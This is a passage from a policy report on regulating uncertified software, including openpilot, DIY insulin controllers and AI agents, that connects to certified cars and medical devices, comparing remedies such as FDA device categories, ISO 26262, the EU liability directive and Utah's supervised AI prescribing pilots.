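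The figures do not show that openpilot is dangerous, either. Two fatal crashes are too few to calculate a reliable rate, and the investigation may find that openpilot was not controlling the car in one of them. For Level 2 systems in general, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars send it detailed data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

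NHTSA could get a better answer by asking comma for mileage during an investigation, which it can do even though the order doesn't require it. The useful figures would be miles driven with openpilot engaged, divided by road type, software version and which system controlled the braking. The agency could then compare the rate of crashes into stopped vehicles with the rate for the same car models using factory systems. There would probably still be too few deaths to compare, but it could compare airbag deployments or sudden braking by drivers instead.

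### The same crash in cars with factory systems

Cars with factory systems hit stopped vehicles too. NHTSA began investigating Ford's BlueCruise after two Mustang Mach-Es struck stationary vehicles in motorway travel lanes. Both crashes happened at night and were fatal, WardsAuto reports. The agency's preliminary work found a potential for "false detection of stationary objects at longer distances", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*.

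Tesla's Autopilot has a longer record of such crashes. The Conversation reports that by June 2022 NHTSA had widened its investigation to 830,000 Teslas, after three more crashes into emergency vehicles since the previous August. The agency had analysed 956 crashes by the time it closed the investigation, according to Quartz.

These cases weaken the argument that comma's crashes happened because its software is outside the car's certification. Ford and Tesla chose their own sensors, brakes and software and could test them together, yet their systems were involved in the same type of crash. Part of the problem is common to Level 2 systems. The software can miss a stationary vehicle or respond too late, and a driver who has come to trust it may not notice in time. Including openpilot in the car's certification would not by itself fix this, because no federal standard tests for these failures.

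Other faults can arise only, or mainly, when someone adds the software later. Installation may disconnect the car's emergency braking, or the car may respond to a braking command in a way that openpilot's developers did not expect. An investigator can look for these faults by checking whether openpilot sent a braking command and whether the car slowed. If openpilot sent no command, the failure resembles the factory cases. If it sent one and the car did not slow, the fault is probably in the connection between the two systems or in the brakes. If the installation disabled emergency braking that would otherwise have activated, the added system made the car less safe even if openpilot worked as its developers intended.

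The difference is also large for repairs. Fortune (2022) reports that in late 2021 Tesla sent its cars an online update to help Autopilot detect emergency lights in poor light. Comma can publish a similar update for openpilot, but it can't make a fork's developers adopt it or their users install it. NHTSA could order comma to recall its devices, and comma might respond by blocking software without the fix. That would reach more cars than a new release alone, but it would also take away users' freedom to modify the software, which is what attracts many of them to openpilot.

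Control over the whole car does not guarantee a successful repair. Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards. By the following May, it had reported 20 crashes in updated cars, and NHTSA was asking how it had developed the update, according to Fortune (2024). These crashes alone do not prove that the update failed, since a fix can reduce crashes without preventing all of them. But NHTSA knew which company had to answer its questions and which cars had the new software. For a fork on a comma device, it might have to find out both before it could judge the repair.

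## Judging an uncertified insulin controller that links approved devices

Some people with diabetes have altered their insulin pumps, much as openpilot's users have altered their cars. They use software that no regulator has reviewed to connect an approved glucose sensor to an approved pump and adjust the dose. Researchers have tested one such system in a randomised trial, and the FDA has cleared a version of another.

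People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Taking too little can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Taking too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, in which glucose falls so low that the person needs someone else's help and may lose consciousness. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a pump supplies a steady background flow of insulin and larger doses at meals. Without a controller, the patient has to read the sensor and adjust the pump day and night.

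The Hospitalist (2022) reports that Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and her partner wrote an algorithm to control insulin delivery and published the code in 2015. Other developers produced Loop, an iPhone app, in the same year. Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, explain that Loop first worked with Medtronic pumps that accepted unsecured remote commands, so a security weakness made the system possible. Up to 9,000 people were using Loop by early 2020.

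### One five-minute cycle

FDA's clearance documents for Tidepool Loop, the certified version of Loop, describe the calculation and are on Innolitics' website. Every five minutes, the app takes a new reading, predicts glucose for up to six hours ahead and changes the background insulin if necessary. It uses settings that a clinician chooses for each patient.

Suppose, for illustration, that one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 50 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. Ten grams of carbohydrate will then raise her glucose by 50 mg/dL.

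| Part of the prediction | Effect (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Current sensor reading | 160 |
| 1.5 units of earlier insulin still to act | −75 |
| 10 grams of carbohydrate still to absorb | +50 |
| Recent trend and correction for earlier errors | +15 |
| Predicted glucose | 150 |

Her target is 110, so she needs 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8 units more. If the app spreads this over half an hour, it raises the pump's rate from her usual 1.0 unit an hour to 2.6. She will receive only about 0.13 extra units before the next reading, when the app recalculates and can reverse the change. For a larger single dose, Tidepool Loop recommends the amount and waits for the patient to confirm it.

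Two settings limit mistakes, a maximum background rate and a safety limit. The app stops the insulin if the current reading or any predicted value falls below the safety limit. Suppose the maximum rate is 3 units an hour, the safety limit is 75 mg/dL, and the sensor reads 100 mg/dL too high for an hour. The app would give about two extra units, enough to lower her glucose to about 50 mg/dL instead of 150. The safety limit would not prevent this, because the app would be comparing it with the same false readings.

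Loop and most similar controllers use conventional prediction algorithms, not machine learning. A person sets the main factors, and anyone with the settings and readings can repeat the calculation. The case is still relevant to AI because a neural network in the same position would rely on the same sensor and command the same pump, and neither device's maker would have tested it. The network would also be harder to test than a formula.

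### The CREATE trial

*Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports the CREATE trial in New Zealand, which tested a modified version of AndroidAPS, a phone app that uses the open-source OpenAPS algorithm. The researchers randomly assigned 44 patients to the app and 53 to a sensor and pump without automation. About half of the patients were children. The main measure was the share of time glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

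| Group | Time in range at the start | Time in range in the last two of 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source controller | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Sensor and pump without automation | 57.7% | 54.5% |

After adjustment, the difference in time in range was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or 3 hours 21 minutes a day. International guidelines recommend spending more than 70 per cent of the day in range. According to the American Diabetes Association's *New Study Shows Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery is a Safe and Effective* (2022), 60 per cent of patients using the controller met this target, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

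Neither group had any severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, which is reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harm. Forty-four patients over 24 weeks is about 20 patient-years, and zero events in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15 per 100 patient-years (3 ÷ 20). Burnside, Lewis and colleagues report in *Extended Use of an Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery System* that both groups then used the controller for another 24 weeks, again without a severe event. That brings the total to roughly 60 patient-years and lowers the upper limit to about 5 per 100 patient-years.

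CREATE's comparison group had no automation, so the trial does not show that an open-source controller is as good as a commercial one. Evidence on that is thinner. *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a four-week trial of AndroidAPS in 20 adults, with results similar to those of commercial systems. A British study covered in *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* found time in range of 78.5 per cent for 30 users of patient-built systems and 68.2 per cent for 38 users of a Medtronic system, but the study was not randomised.

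Participants in CREATE also had help that a patient working alone would not have. The trial's registry entry, ANZCTR's *Assessing efficacy and safety of Automated Insulin Delivery utilizing open source technology* (2020), describes a locked-down app on a phone that the researchers supplied, at least six scheduled visits and a private forum for participants. About three months in, the pumps' batteries began running down within hours or days, so the researchers paused recruitment and had the pumps refurbished. A patient with a home-made system would have had to work out the cause and find another pump. MedTech Dive reports that the researchers later described hardware faults, not the algorithm, as the main burden on patients.

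The investigators also set the glucose targets. Diana Isaacs, a diabetes pharmacist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the trial was therefore not "a true mirror of the real world."

### People who chose the system themselves

Lum and colleagues studied six months of unsupervised use by 558 new Loop users in the United States, aged 1 to 71. Average time in range rose from 67 to 73 per cent, and no participant had confirmed ketoacidosis. Participants had 51 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia, a rate of 18.7 per 100 patient-years, compared with 181 per 100 patient-years in the three months before they joined. The researchers attributed one of the 51 episodes to Loop.

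The fall in severe hypoglycaemia probably overstates the benefit. Participants reported the earlier episodes from memory, whereas during the study the researchers prompted them every week and counted only confirmed episodes. Some people may also have started Loop after an unusually bad few months and would have improved anyway. With no comparison group, the study can't separate these effects from Loop's.

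The participants were also unusual. Of those who reported their income, 70 per cent lived in households earning $100,000 or more a year, and most already had good glucose control. People like this may be better at noticing a fault and can more easily afford spare parts. The benefit looked similar among poorer participants and those with worse control, but there were few of them.

CREATE partly answers this concern, because most of its participants had never used an automated system, so the benefit is not confined to enthusiasts. More recent surveys have the same weakness as the Loop study, in that they tend to miss people who stopped using the system. Ventura, Messias and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical characteristics, glycemic control & quality of life of patients using Android*, found 78.5 per cent of time in range among 62 AndroidAPS users in Brazil.

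Evidence for one controller is also a poor guide to another. In *Full closed loop open‐source algorithm performance comparison in pigs with diabetes*, researchers ran AndroidAPS and Loop without entering meals in either. The pigs' glucose was in range 58 per cent of the time with AndroidAPS and 35 per cent with Loop. Loop is designed to rely on meal entries, so the test is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use, but it shows how much performance can change when someone uses a controller in a new way.

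There is good evidence that these controllers improve glucose control for people who have support or are well prepared. The evidence is much weaker on rare harms and on patients who combine parts that no study has tested together.

### The overdose behind FDA's 2019 warning

In May 2019 the FDA warned patients about unauthorised diabetes devices after one patient received an overdose of insulin and needed medical treatment. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019), the patient had an authorised glucose sensor, but an unauthorised device picked up its signal and converted it to a glucose value with a different algorithm. The values were repeatedly too high, so an unauthorised dosing system gave too much insulin.

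The FDA could not tell whether the glucose device had produced false values or the dosing software had misread its signal. Another program had replaced part of a certified product, so an investigator in such a case has to check more than the sensor's brand.

One report can't show how often such overdoses happen. When a patient builds a controller, no manufacturer has a duty to report its failures, so other overdoses may have gone unrecorded. In the warning, the FDA accused companies of illegally marketing unauthorised devices and components. It recommended that the patients who combined them use only devices it had reviewed, but did not threaten those patients.

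### Separate categories for sensors, pumps and controllers

FDA had begun to provide for mixed systems before the warning. In 2018 and 2019 it created three device categories, each after a company asked it to classify a new product, and it later published the conditions for these categories as regulations.

| Category | Created | First product | Examples of conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated glucose sensor | March 2018 | Dexcom G6 | Meet accuracy limits; send data securely; avoid significant gaps in the data |
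| Pump that accepts an outside controller | February 2019 | Tandem t:slim X2 | Verify the connected device; handle out-of-range data safely; keep therapy safe if the connection drops |
| Interoperable controller | December 2019 | Tandem Control-IQ | Provide clinical data; define which sensors and pumps may connect; control hazards from lost connections |

These conditions address several of the failures described above. One condition in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) is that, in the clinical study, the true glucose value must never be below 70 mg/dL when the sensor reads above 180 mg/dL. This guards against the most dangerous kind of false high reading. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) normally allows a controller to take glucose readings only from sensors in this category and to command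 only pumps in the matching category.

The pump must record the commands it receives and the insulin it delivers. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) lists the inability to find the source of a dosing error as a separate risk. Such records from the pump and controller would have given investigators of the 2019 overdose a much better chance of finding the fault.

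The controller's maker must also agree with the makers of connected devices on who handles complaints, investigates faults and reports harm, because a patient may complain to the pump's maker about an overdose caused by an error in the controller.

Separate categories also spare FDA from reviewing every possible system from scratch. Four sensors, five pumps and three controllers can form 60 systems, but they are only 12 products. Patients still can't combine these products freely. The controller's maker must show how it will check each connected device and must name the compatible ones in its labelling. FDA still uses the controller category, and its *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) added a Medtronic algorithm to it in February 2026.

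### How Loop became a certified product

Tidepool, a diabetes non-profit, decided in 2018 to take Loop through FDA review, according to DiabetesWise's *Tidepool Loop*. Lum and colleagues' study supplied the clinical evidence, so data from patients who had used an uncertified system helped to certify its successor. Tidepool had an interest in the result and employed some of the study's authors.

Tidepool's main analysis covered the 175 participants who most closely matched its intended users. They were at least six years old, used one of two types of insulin and kept their settings within the planned limits at least 90 per cent of the time. Their time in range rose from 62 to 70 per cent, Innolitics reports. Severe hypoglycaemia fell from 192 to 42.3 episodes per 100 patient-years. The lower rate is still more than twice that among all 558 new users, though it is based on only 23 episodes.

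Tidepool also changed the product so that a clinician has to prescribe the initial settings, the app restricts the range of those settings, and patients must complete training before they start. The company tested the app with 51 people in simulated use and ran more than 2,900 automated tests. It used simulated sensors and pumps to check the controller separately from any particular device.

FDA cleared Tidepool Loop on 23 January 2023, 767 days into the process. The clearance named a sensor but no pump. FDA reviewed Tidepool's plan for testing future pumps and barred distribution until a pump met the criteria. The app's release therefore also depended on another company's willingness to build a compatible pump. Later in 2023, Medtronic and Tidepool dropped their plan for one, and the pump maker Insulet concentrated on its own automated system.

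Isaacs expects some patients to stay with uncertified open-source systems, even though Tidepool Loop is certified, because they want lower glucose targets. Tidepool Loop's target for normal operation can't be set below 87 mg/dL, although its pre-meal and workout targets can go lower. Those patients would be accepting a greater risk of hypoglycaemia in exchange for tighter control, with no manufacturer limiting how low they set the target.

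### Adding machine learning or a language model

FDA's controller category does not depend on the type of algorithm, so a neural network that set insulin doses would face the same conditions as Loop, though some would be harder to meet. Tidepool can work out from a formula how its app will respond to an unusual reading, while the network's maker would have to test many such readings and repeat the tests after retraining. The maker could keep the maximum rate and safety limit in ordinary code. That would slow an overdose but, as the false sensor example shows, might not prevent it.

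A language model could affect the dose without being part of the controller. The conditions restrict where glucose readings come from, but patients enter their own carbohydrate counts, which can come from anywhere. Suppose the patient in the earlier example describes a meal to a chatbot, which estimates 60 grams of carbohydrate when the meal contains 20. She enters 60, and the app recommends six units instead of two. The four extra units could lower her glucose by 200 mg/dL. The app can stop her background insulin once it predicts a low, but that withholds only one unit an hour.

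If a general chatbot estimates the user's meal, her confirmation of the dose offers little protection, because she is relying on the same estimate. The maker of UpDoc, the cleared insulin app, is responsible for the app's conversation software, but it is unclear who would be responsible for the chatbot's estimate.

### What a general-purpose agent lacks

Loop had several advantages on its way to certification. The sensor measured the outcome directly, up to 288 times a day, so researchers could see within weeks whether the controller worked. The controller had a narrow function, mainly setting an insulin rate between zero and a maximum. Its connections to other devices were specific enough for the FDA to set conditions for them. Tidepool was also willing to become the manufacturer and take on the legal duties of that role.

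A general-purpose agent might read a hospital's records, call certified tools and draft treatment plans. No sensor measures whether a plan was right, and a missed diagnosis may come to light only months later. Clinicians can check a sample of the agent's work, but they will produce far less data than a glucose sensor, and they may disagree about the right answer.

The agent's function is also much broader than Loop's. A tester can try Loop with readings across the sensor's whole range, but can't try an agent with every possible record and request. A hospital could make the agent much easier to test by narrowing its task, for instance by letting it call only one calculator and return the result unchanged, but the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it attractive.

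MCP gives agents a common way to connect to tools, which is only part of what FDA required of insulin devices. The protocol does not set a minimum accuracy for a tool's data or specify what treatment should continue if the connection fails. The makers of an agent and a tool could agree on such conditions for a particular use, but the conditions would be hard to write for every tool an agent might call.

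A willing manufacturer is the one advantage that doesn't depend on the technology. The developer of a general-purpose model may not want the role, but a company that sells the agent to hospitals could take it on, as Tidepool did for code that volunteers had written. That company would have to choose a specific use, gather evidence for it and control later versions of a model that another company may own. Tidepool's task was easier because it could freeze the version of Loop it submitted and decide when to change it.

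## Choosing a way to close an oversight gap

Tidepool closed the gap around Loop by becoming its manufacturer and taking it through FDA review. Often no company will do that, or the review would cost more than the risk justifies. A regulator can then set conditions for the connection between the certified product and the outside component, or assign duties to the hospital, broker or owner who combines them. It can also let a few makers supply their software under supervision while they gather evidence. If it does none of these, anyone harmed has to rely on liability law.

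| Remedy | What it requires | Who pays first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the component inside the certified product | A manufacturer willing to answer for the whole | The manufacturer | Unintended uses, and software that someone adds later |
| Set conditions at the connection | Written assumptions that someone can test | The makers of both parts | Bad judgements based on valid data |
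| Give duties to whoever combines the parts | Staff, test cases and access to logs | The hospital, broker or owner | Rare errors at small sites, and unannounced updates |
| Rely on liability | A victim who can trace the harm and a defendant who can pay | The victim, until a claim succeeds | Harm that nobody connects with the software |
| Allow supervised use | Limits on use, reviewers and a date for a decision | The maker and the reviewing clinicians | Rare harm, and errors after supervision loosens |

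### Bringing the component inside the product

When a component becomes part of a certified product, one manufacturer has to test the combination, control changes, report harm and fix faults. FDA's clearance of UpDoc, for example, covers the app's conversation software as well as its dosing algorithm.

This remedy depends on the quality of the certification. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports that only three of more than 1,300 cleared devices had been evaluated for patient outcomes. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data from outside the sets used to develop them. About half of the systems lost no more than 5 per cent of their accuracy, but a few lost more than 20 per cent. A hospital would still have to test a certified combination on its own patients.

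Certification also covers only the intended use. Kim gives the example of Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which notifies a doctor when a scan may show a stroke so that the doctor reads it sooner. The FDA authorised it to prioritise scans, not to diagnose. If the notifications are usually right, doctors may start to treat them as diagnoses. An agent could make the same mistake faster by writing "no sign of stroke" whenever the tool sent no notification.

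Kim suggests that FDA could review medical AI as it reviews drugs, with clinical trials, or create a new centre for it. Trials would reveal problems that a comparison with an older device misses. They would also be slow and expensive, and a trial of one language model provides little evidence about its replacement. The delay and expense may be justified for software that chooses a treatment, but are hard to justify for a program that puts reports in date order.

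### Conditions at the connection

Car makers already have a method for parts that suppliers develop separately. The supplier of a chip or steering controller may not know which car will use it. The car safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the rest of the car, known as *assumptions of use*. The company that builds the part into a car has to check that each assumption holds for that car.

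Suppose the maker of a steering controller assumes that the system sending the commands will detect its own faults and stop within 0.2 seconds. Someone then connects a system that takes a full second. If a faulty command accelerates the car sideways at 2.5 metres per second squared, the car moves

½ × 2.5 × 0.2² = 0.05 metres in 0.2 seconds, but ½ × 2.5 × 1² = 1.25 metres in one second.

In the earlier example of a US motorway lane, the car had 0.95 metres on each side, so it would cross the line. The controller would have worked as it did in its maker's tests, and the added system might also meet its own specification.

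Under ISO 26262, a car maker that found this mismatch would analyse its effect on safety. It could then accept the mismatch if it was safe, change the car's design or ask the supplier to change the part. An owner who adds a device after sale has no such process and will rarely have seen the supplier's assumptions.

IEC 62304, the standard for developing and maintaining medical device software, deals with the related problem of device makers using software they did not write, as they often do with operating systems. The standard's term for this is "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. It covers generally available software not developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records.

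A maker may use SOUP but must record exactly which version is in the device. For all but the lowest safety class, it must also specify what the device needs from the software, consider how a failure could contribute to harm, and check the supplier's published list of known faults if a failure could be dangerous. When the software changes, the maker must analyse whether the change creates a new hazard.

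A general-purpose language model fits this definition, but it is hard to manage as SOUP. Its developer may change a hosted model without giving it a new version name. Published fault lists are also unlikely to include an error such as omitting the word "possible" from one ECG report in 400, so the device maker has to measure that itself. The standard guides device makers and does not require a hospital to analyse an agent that it puts around the finished product.

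FDA has floated an idea that would help with unannounced changes. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a model's developer could confidentially file details of its training data, known failures and commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary, and FDA asks what would persuade developers to file.

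Conditions work best when a program can check them. FDA's categories for interoperable insulin devices restrict which sensors a controller may use, the Lübeck gateway rejects outdated readings, and the market access rule requires brokers to block oversized orders. However, a reading or order can pass these checks and still lead to an unwise treatment or investment.

### Duties for whoever combines the parts

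Unlike either maker alone, a hospital can see both products, the patients, and the results. In an interview with Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, the researcher Alon Bergman advises hospitals to control how they buy, test, monitor, and retire AI tools. He considers testing on local patients "nonnegotiable" and cites the Epic sepsis model as the reason.

The burden falls on the institutions that use the software, including those least able to test it. Bergman suggests that clinical AI could benefit a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors, but such a centre would also have few people to check the AI's work. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes one proposed solution, in which health systems with AI expertise act as "implementation centers" and host supervised trials of new tools. A small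 clinic could then start from their results and check only what differs locally, such as its record system.

A duty is of little use if its holder lacks the power to carry it out. A hospital can't retest a model if nobody tells it the model has changed, so its contract has to require notice and, ideally, let it keep the old version during testing. A broker has that power mainly over the agents on its own menu. A car owner has almost none, so giving the owner all the duties would identify someone to blame without making the car much safer.

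### Liability under the new EU directive

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. The rules apply, through national laws, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. They explicitly cover software, whether it comes on a device or runs in the cloud.

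A component can be physical or digital, and it can be part of a product or connected to it. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the victim can claim against the manufacturers of both. But a component counts only if the product's manufacturer supplied it or agreed to the connection. If a hospital connects an AI agent to a scanner without its manufacturer's agreement, the manufacturer isn't responsible for the agent.

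A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes the manufacturer's place. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it doesn't, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The legal research service DataGuidance notes that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can qualify. Product Law Perspective (2026) explains that the change can also bring an older product under the new rules.

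The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is still liable for defects in it, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. Software counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Comma would struggle to use this exception in Europe because it sells the device that runs openpilot, while a hobbyist who published a free fork would have a much better case.

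Suppose company A makes a certified tool that finds lung nodules on CT scans. Company B sells an AI assistant that turns the tool's report into a follow-up plan. The tool reports "9 mm nodule, image blurred, repeat scan", but the assistant leaves out the blurring and the repeat scan. The radiologist signs the plan, and a year later the patient has advanced cancer.

| How the assistant came to be there | Probable target of a claim under the directive |
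|---|---|
| The hospital bought it from B and connected it | B |
| A agreed to the connection and sold both together | A and B |
| Company C retrained it for a riskier purpose and resold it | C |
| B used a volunteer's free code, which caused the fault | B, but not the volunteer |
| The hospital built it for its own use | Possibly the hospital |

In the first case, A could still be liable if its own tool was defective, for example because it was unsafe with the kind of software A should have expected hospitals to connect to it. The last case is uncertain. DataGuidance points out that the definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, but the hospital could dispute whether it used the assistant commercially.

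The patient must prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. These measures help a patient who suspects the assistant, but not one who believes that the cancer grew quickly.

Unlike the other remedies, liability doesn't require a regulator to foresee every combination of products. A maker that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to test unusual combinations, while the maker of a harmless scheduling tool would expect to pay little. But compensation can't undo a late diagnosis. The directive also covers injury, some damage to property and lost data, and leaves purely financial losses to other law, so it wouldn't help the bakery that lost its loan or the investor whose agent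 bought an unsuitable share.

### Supervised use while evidence is gathered

Under FDA's *Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2025), selected companies can supply digital devices for chronic conditions before the agency has authorised them for that use. The agency plans to accept about ten US-based makers in each of four clinical areas. The device must have no potential for serious harm. Clinicians supervise its use, and it must be part of care under a Medicare payment model that rewards better outcomes.

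In return for FDA's enforcement discretion, the maker collects data on how the device performs and shares it with the agency. FDA expects the maker to use this data in a later application. A maker may also ask FDA not to enforce the informed consent and ethics review requirements for clinical investigations. This request deserves more scrutiny than the delay in authorisation, because patients should know they are helping to produce the evidence. FDA acknowledges in *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) that it has not yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for these uses.

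MedTech Dive reports that the agency had picked four participants by August 2026. One of them, Limbic, offers therapy for depression and anxiety through an AI voice agent that patients call. Its software checks what the patient says before passing it to a language model, and checks the model's reply before the patient hears it. Licensed clinicians supervise every patient and can take over. Limbic excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia and several other conditions.

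Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes Limbic's main study, which randomly assigned 227 volunteers to one session with a human therapist, a language model alone or the same model inside Limbic's software. Clinicians graded the transcripts without knowing which group each came from. Limbic's version averaged 4.5 on a scale for grading therapists, compared with 3.2 for the model alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists. Four language models performed similarly inside the software, which is useful evidence for a maker that will have to replace its model.

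The study measured the quality of one conversation, not whether anyone recovered. Limbic's detector for messages about suicide or abuse also had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of risky messages that the detector finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. If those two shares were equal, the detector would miss about three risky messages in ten. The supervising clinicians therefore still need to look for risky messages that the detector misses, even though Limbic screens out patients with known suicidal thoughts.

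Britain's AI Airlock, which the MHRA launched in 2024, lets makers and regulators try out rules before applying them to products in use. In one project, the team tested a language model that summarises medical text. The team wanted to know whether a predetermined change control plan, like those the FDA accepts, could cover replacing the model or changing its instructions. Monitoring for signs of declining performance would trigger a change and then show whether it had worked.

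AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* reports that this combination can be effective if the plan includes sound tests and the product keeps its intended use. The team used synthetic data, so no patient was at risk, but the project could not show how often doctors would notice a bad summary. The Airlock can help a regulator write a better rule for updates, but it provides much weaker evidence that a particular summariser is safe.

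### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

Utah goes further by letting AI make decisions about real patients. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, choosing from a short list of treatments for the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

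- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect.
- From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
- After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits the pilot to 12 months and to the services in Nolla's proposal. The company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Federal law still applies, so the agreement does not settle whether FDA would consider the software a device.

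Loosening supervision in stages is sensible, but it can't rule out rare harm. If physicians found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent, and after 500 patients without one it could still be about 0.6 per cent. If the software made a serious mistake once in 1,000 patients, there would be a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 500 (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but it is too great to justify letting software prescribe blood thinners. A major update should also restart the count, since the earlier results came from the old version.

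In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The state also receives monthly reports and can change or cancel the pilot.

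That answer was good for the pilot as it stood in April, but less convincing for the final stage, in which physicians see only a sample of renewals. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes a sample of about 10 per cent, which begins once physicians have verified 250 renewals in each class of drug. If 10 of the next 1,000 renewals were wrong, there would be roughly a one in three chance that the sample contained none of them. The state could improve the odds of catching errors by sampling more of the cases likely to go wrong, such as patients who take many drugs.

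### Authorising firms or general-purpose tools

These remedies all deal with one use at a time, while a general-purpose model may have thousands. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) suggested in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* that FDA could authorise "generalized" decision support. They also mentioned authorising firms instead of products, but warned that this might not guarantee safety and effectiveness.

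FDA tested the second idea in a pilot precertification program that it began in 2017 with nine companies, including Tidepool. The pilot explored whether a firm with a good record of building and monitoring software could face less review of each product. FDA ended the pilot in 2022 and concluded that such a system would need new legislation.

Epic's models show the problem with trusting the firm. Epic's deterioration index held up in outside tests, but its first sepsis model did not. A review of the company's staff and procedures might have improved the sepsis model, but a hospital could not have learned from it which model to trust. Authorising firms makes more sense for controlling small updates than for deciding whether a new product works.

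Other proposals would license the AI much as states license doctors. Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel want Congress to create a federal office to issue the licences. Bergman told Penn LDI that a system would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination. It would then work under supervision in a particular clinic and receive a temporary licence for defined tasks there. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would leave licensing to the states. Bergman prefers a single federal standard of competence, with states deciding what the AI may do.

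An examination would not have revealed most of the errors that the agent studies found. A model that can calculate stroke risk can still enter the wrong date, skip the calculator or abandon a correct reading after a false tool result. The supervised period is therefore the most valuable part of the licensing proposal, provided the AI uses the same tools and records as it will afterwards.

FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* combines the two approaches. It suggests tests of general skills, including whether an agent recognises tool errors and stops for human approval before an irreversible step. Innolitics notes that these tests would apply to the finished product as used, not to the language model alone, which would suit an agent wrapper well. But the paper is only a request for comments, and FDA has not decided whether it would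 need new powers.

### The cost of a wider boundary

A wider boundary would cover more of the dangerous software, but also a lot of harmless software. If certification cost $300,000, a company with 1,000 hospital customers would spend $300 per customer, while one with 20 would spend $15,000. The smaller company might abandon a useful tool or sell itself to a larger competitor. If a hospital then had no approved summariser, its doctors might paste reports into chatbots on their own phones, where the hospital would have no log of what they did and no control over which version they used.

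Some makers will also redesign a product to keep it outside the regulatory boundary. In June 2026, FDA dropped its warning letter to WHOOP after the company changed its blood pressure feature to fit the wellness rules (Reuter, 2026, *FDA drops Whoop warning letter over blood pressure feature*). Such a redesign can be a good result if it stops people from using a rough estimate to adjust their medicine, but the risk remains if they use the estimate as before.

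The objection is strong against full certification for every AI tool that handles medical data, but much weaker against duties that take little work, such as naming a person to receive complaints or telling customers before a model changes. In its discussion paper, FDA proposes to judge a product by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice about a cream for poison ivy would then need little evidence and advice about insulin doses would need much more, even if both came from the same model. A regulator could start by requiring nearly everyone to give notice of changes and report incidents, and reserve outside review for products that score high on both measures.

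### A hospital adds an agent to a cleared imaging tool

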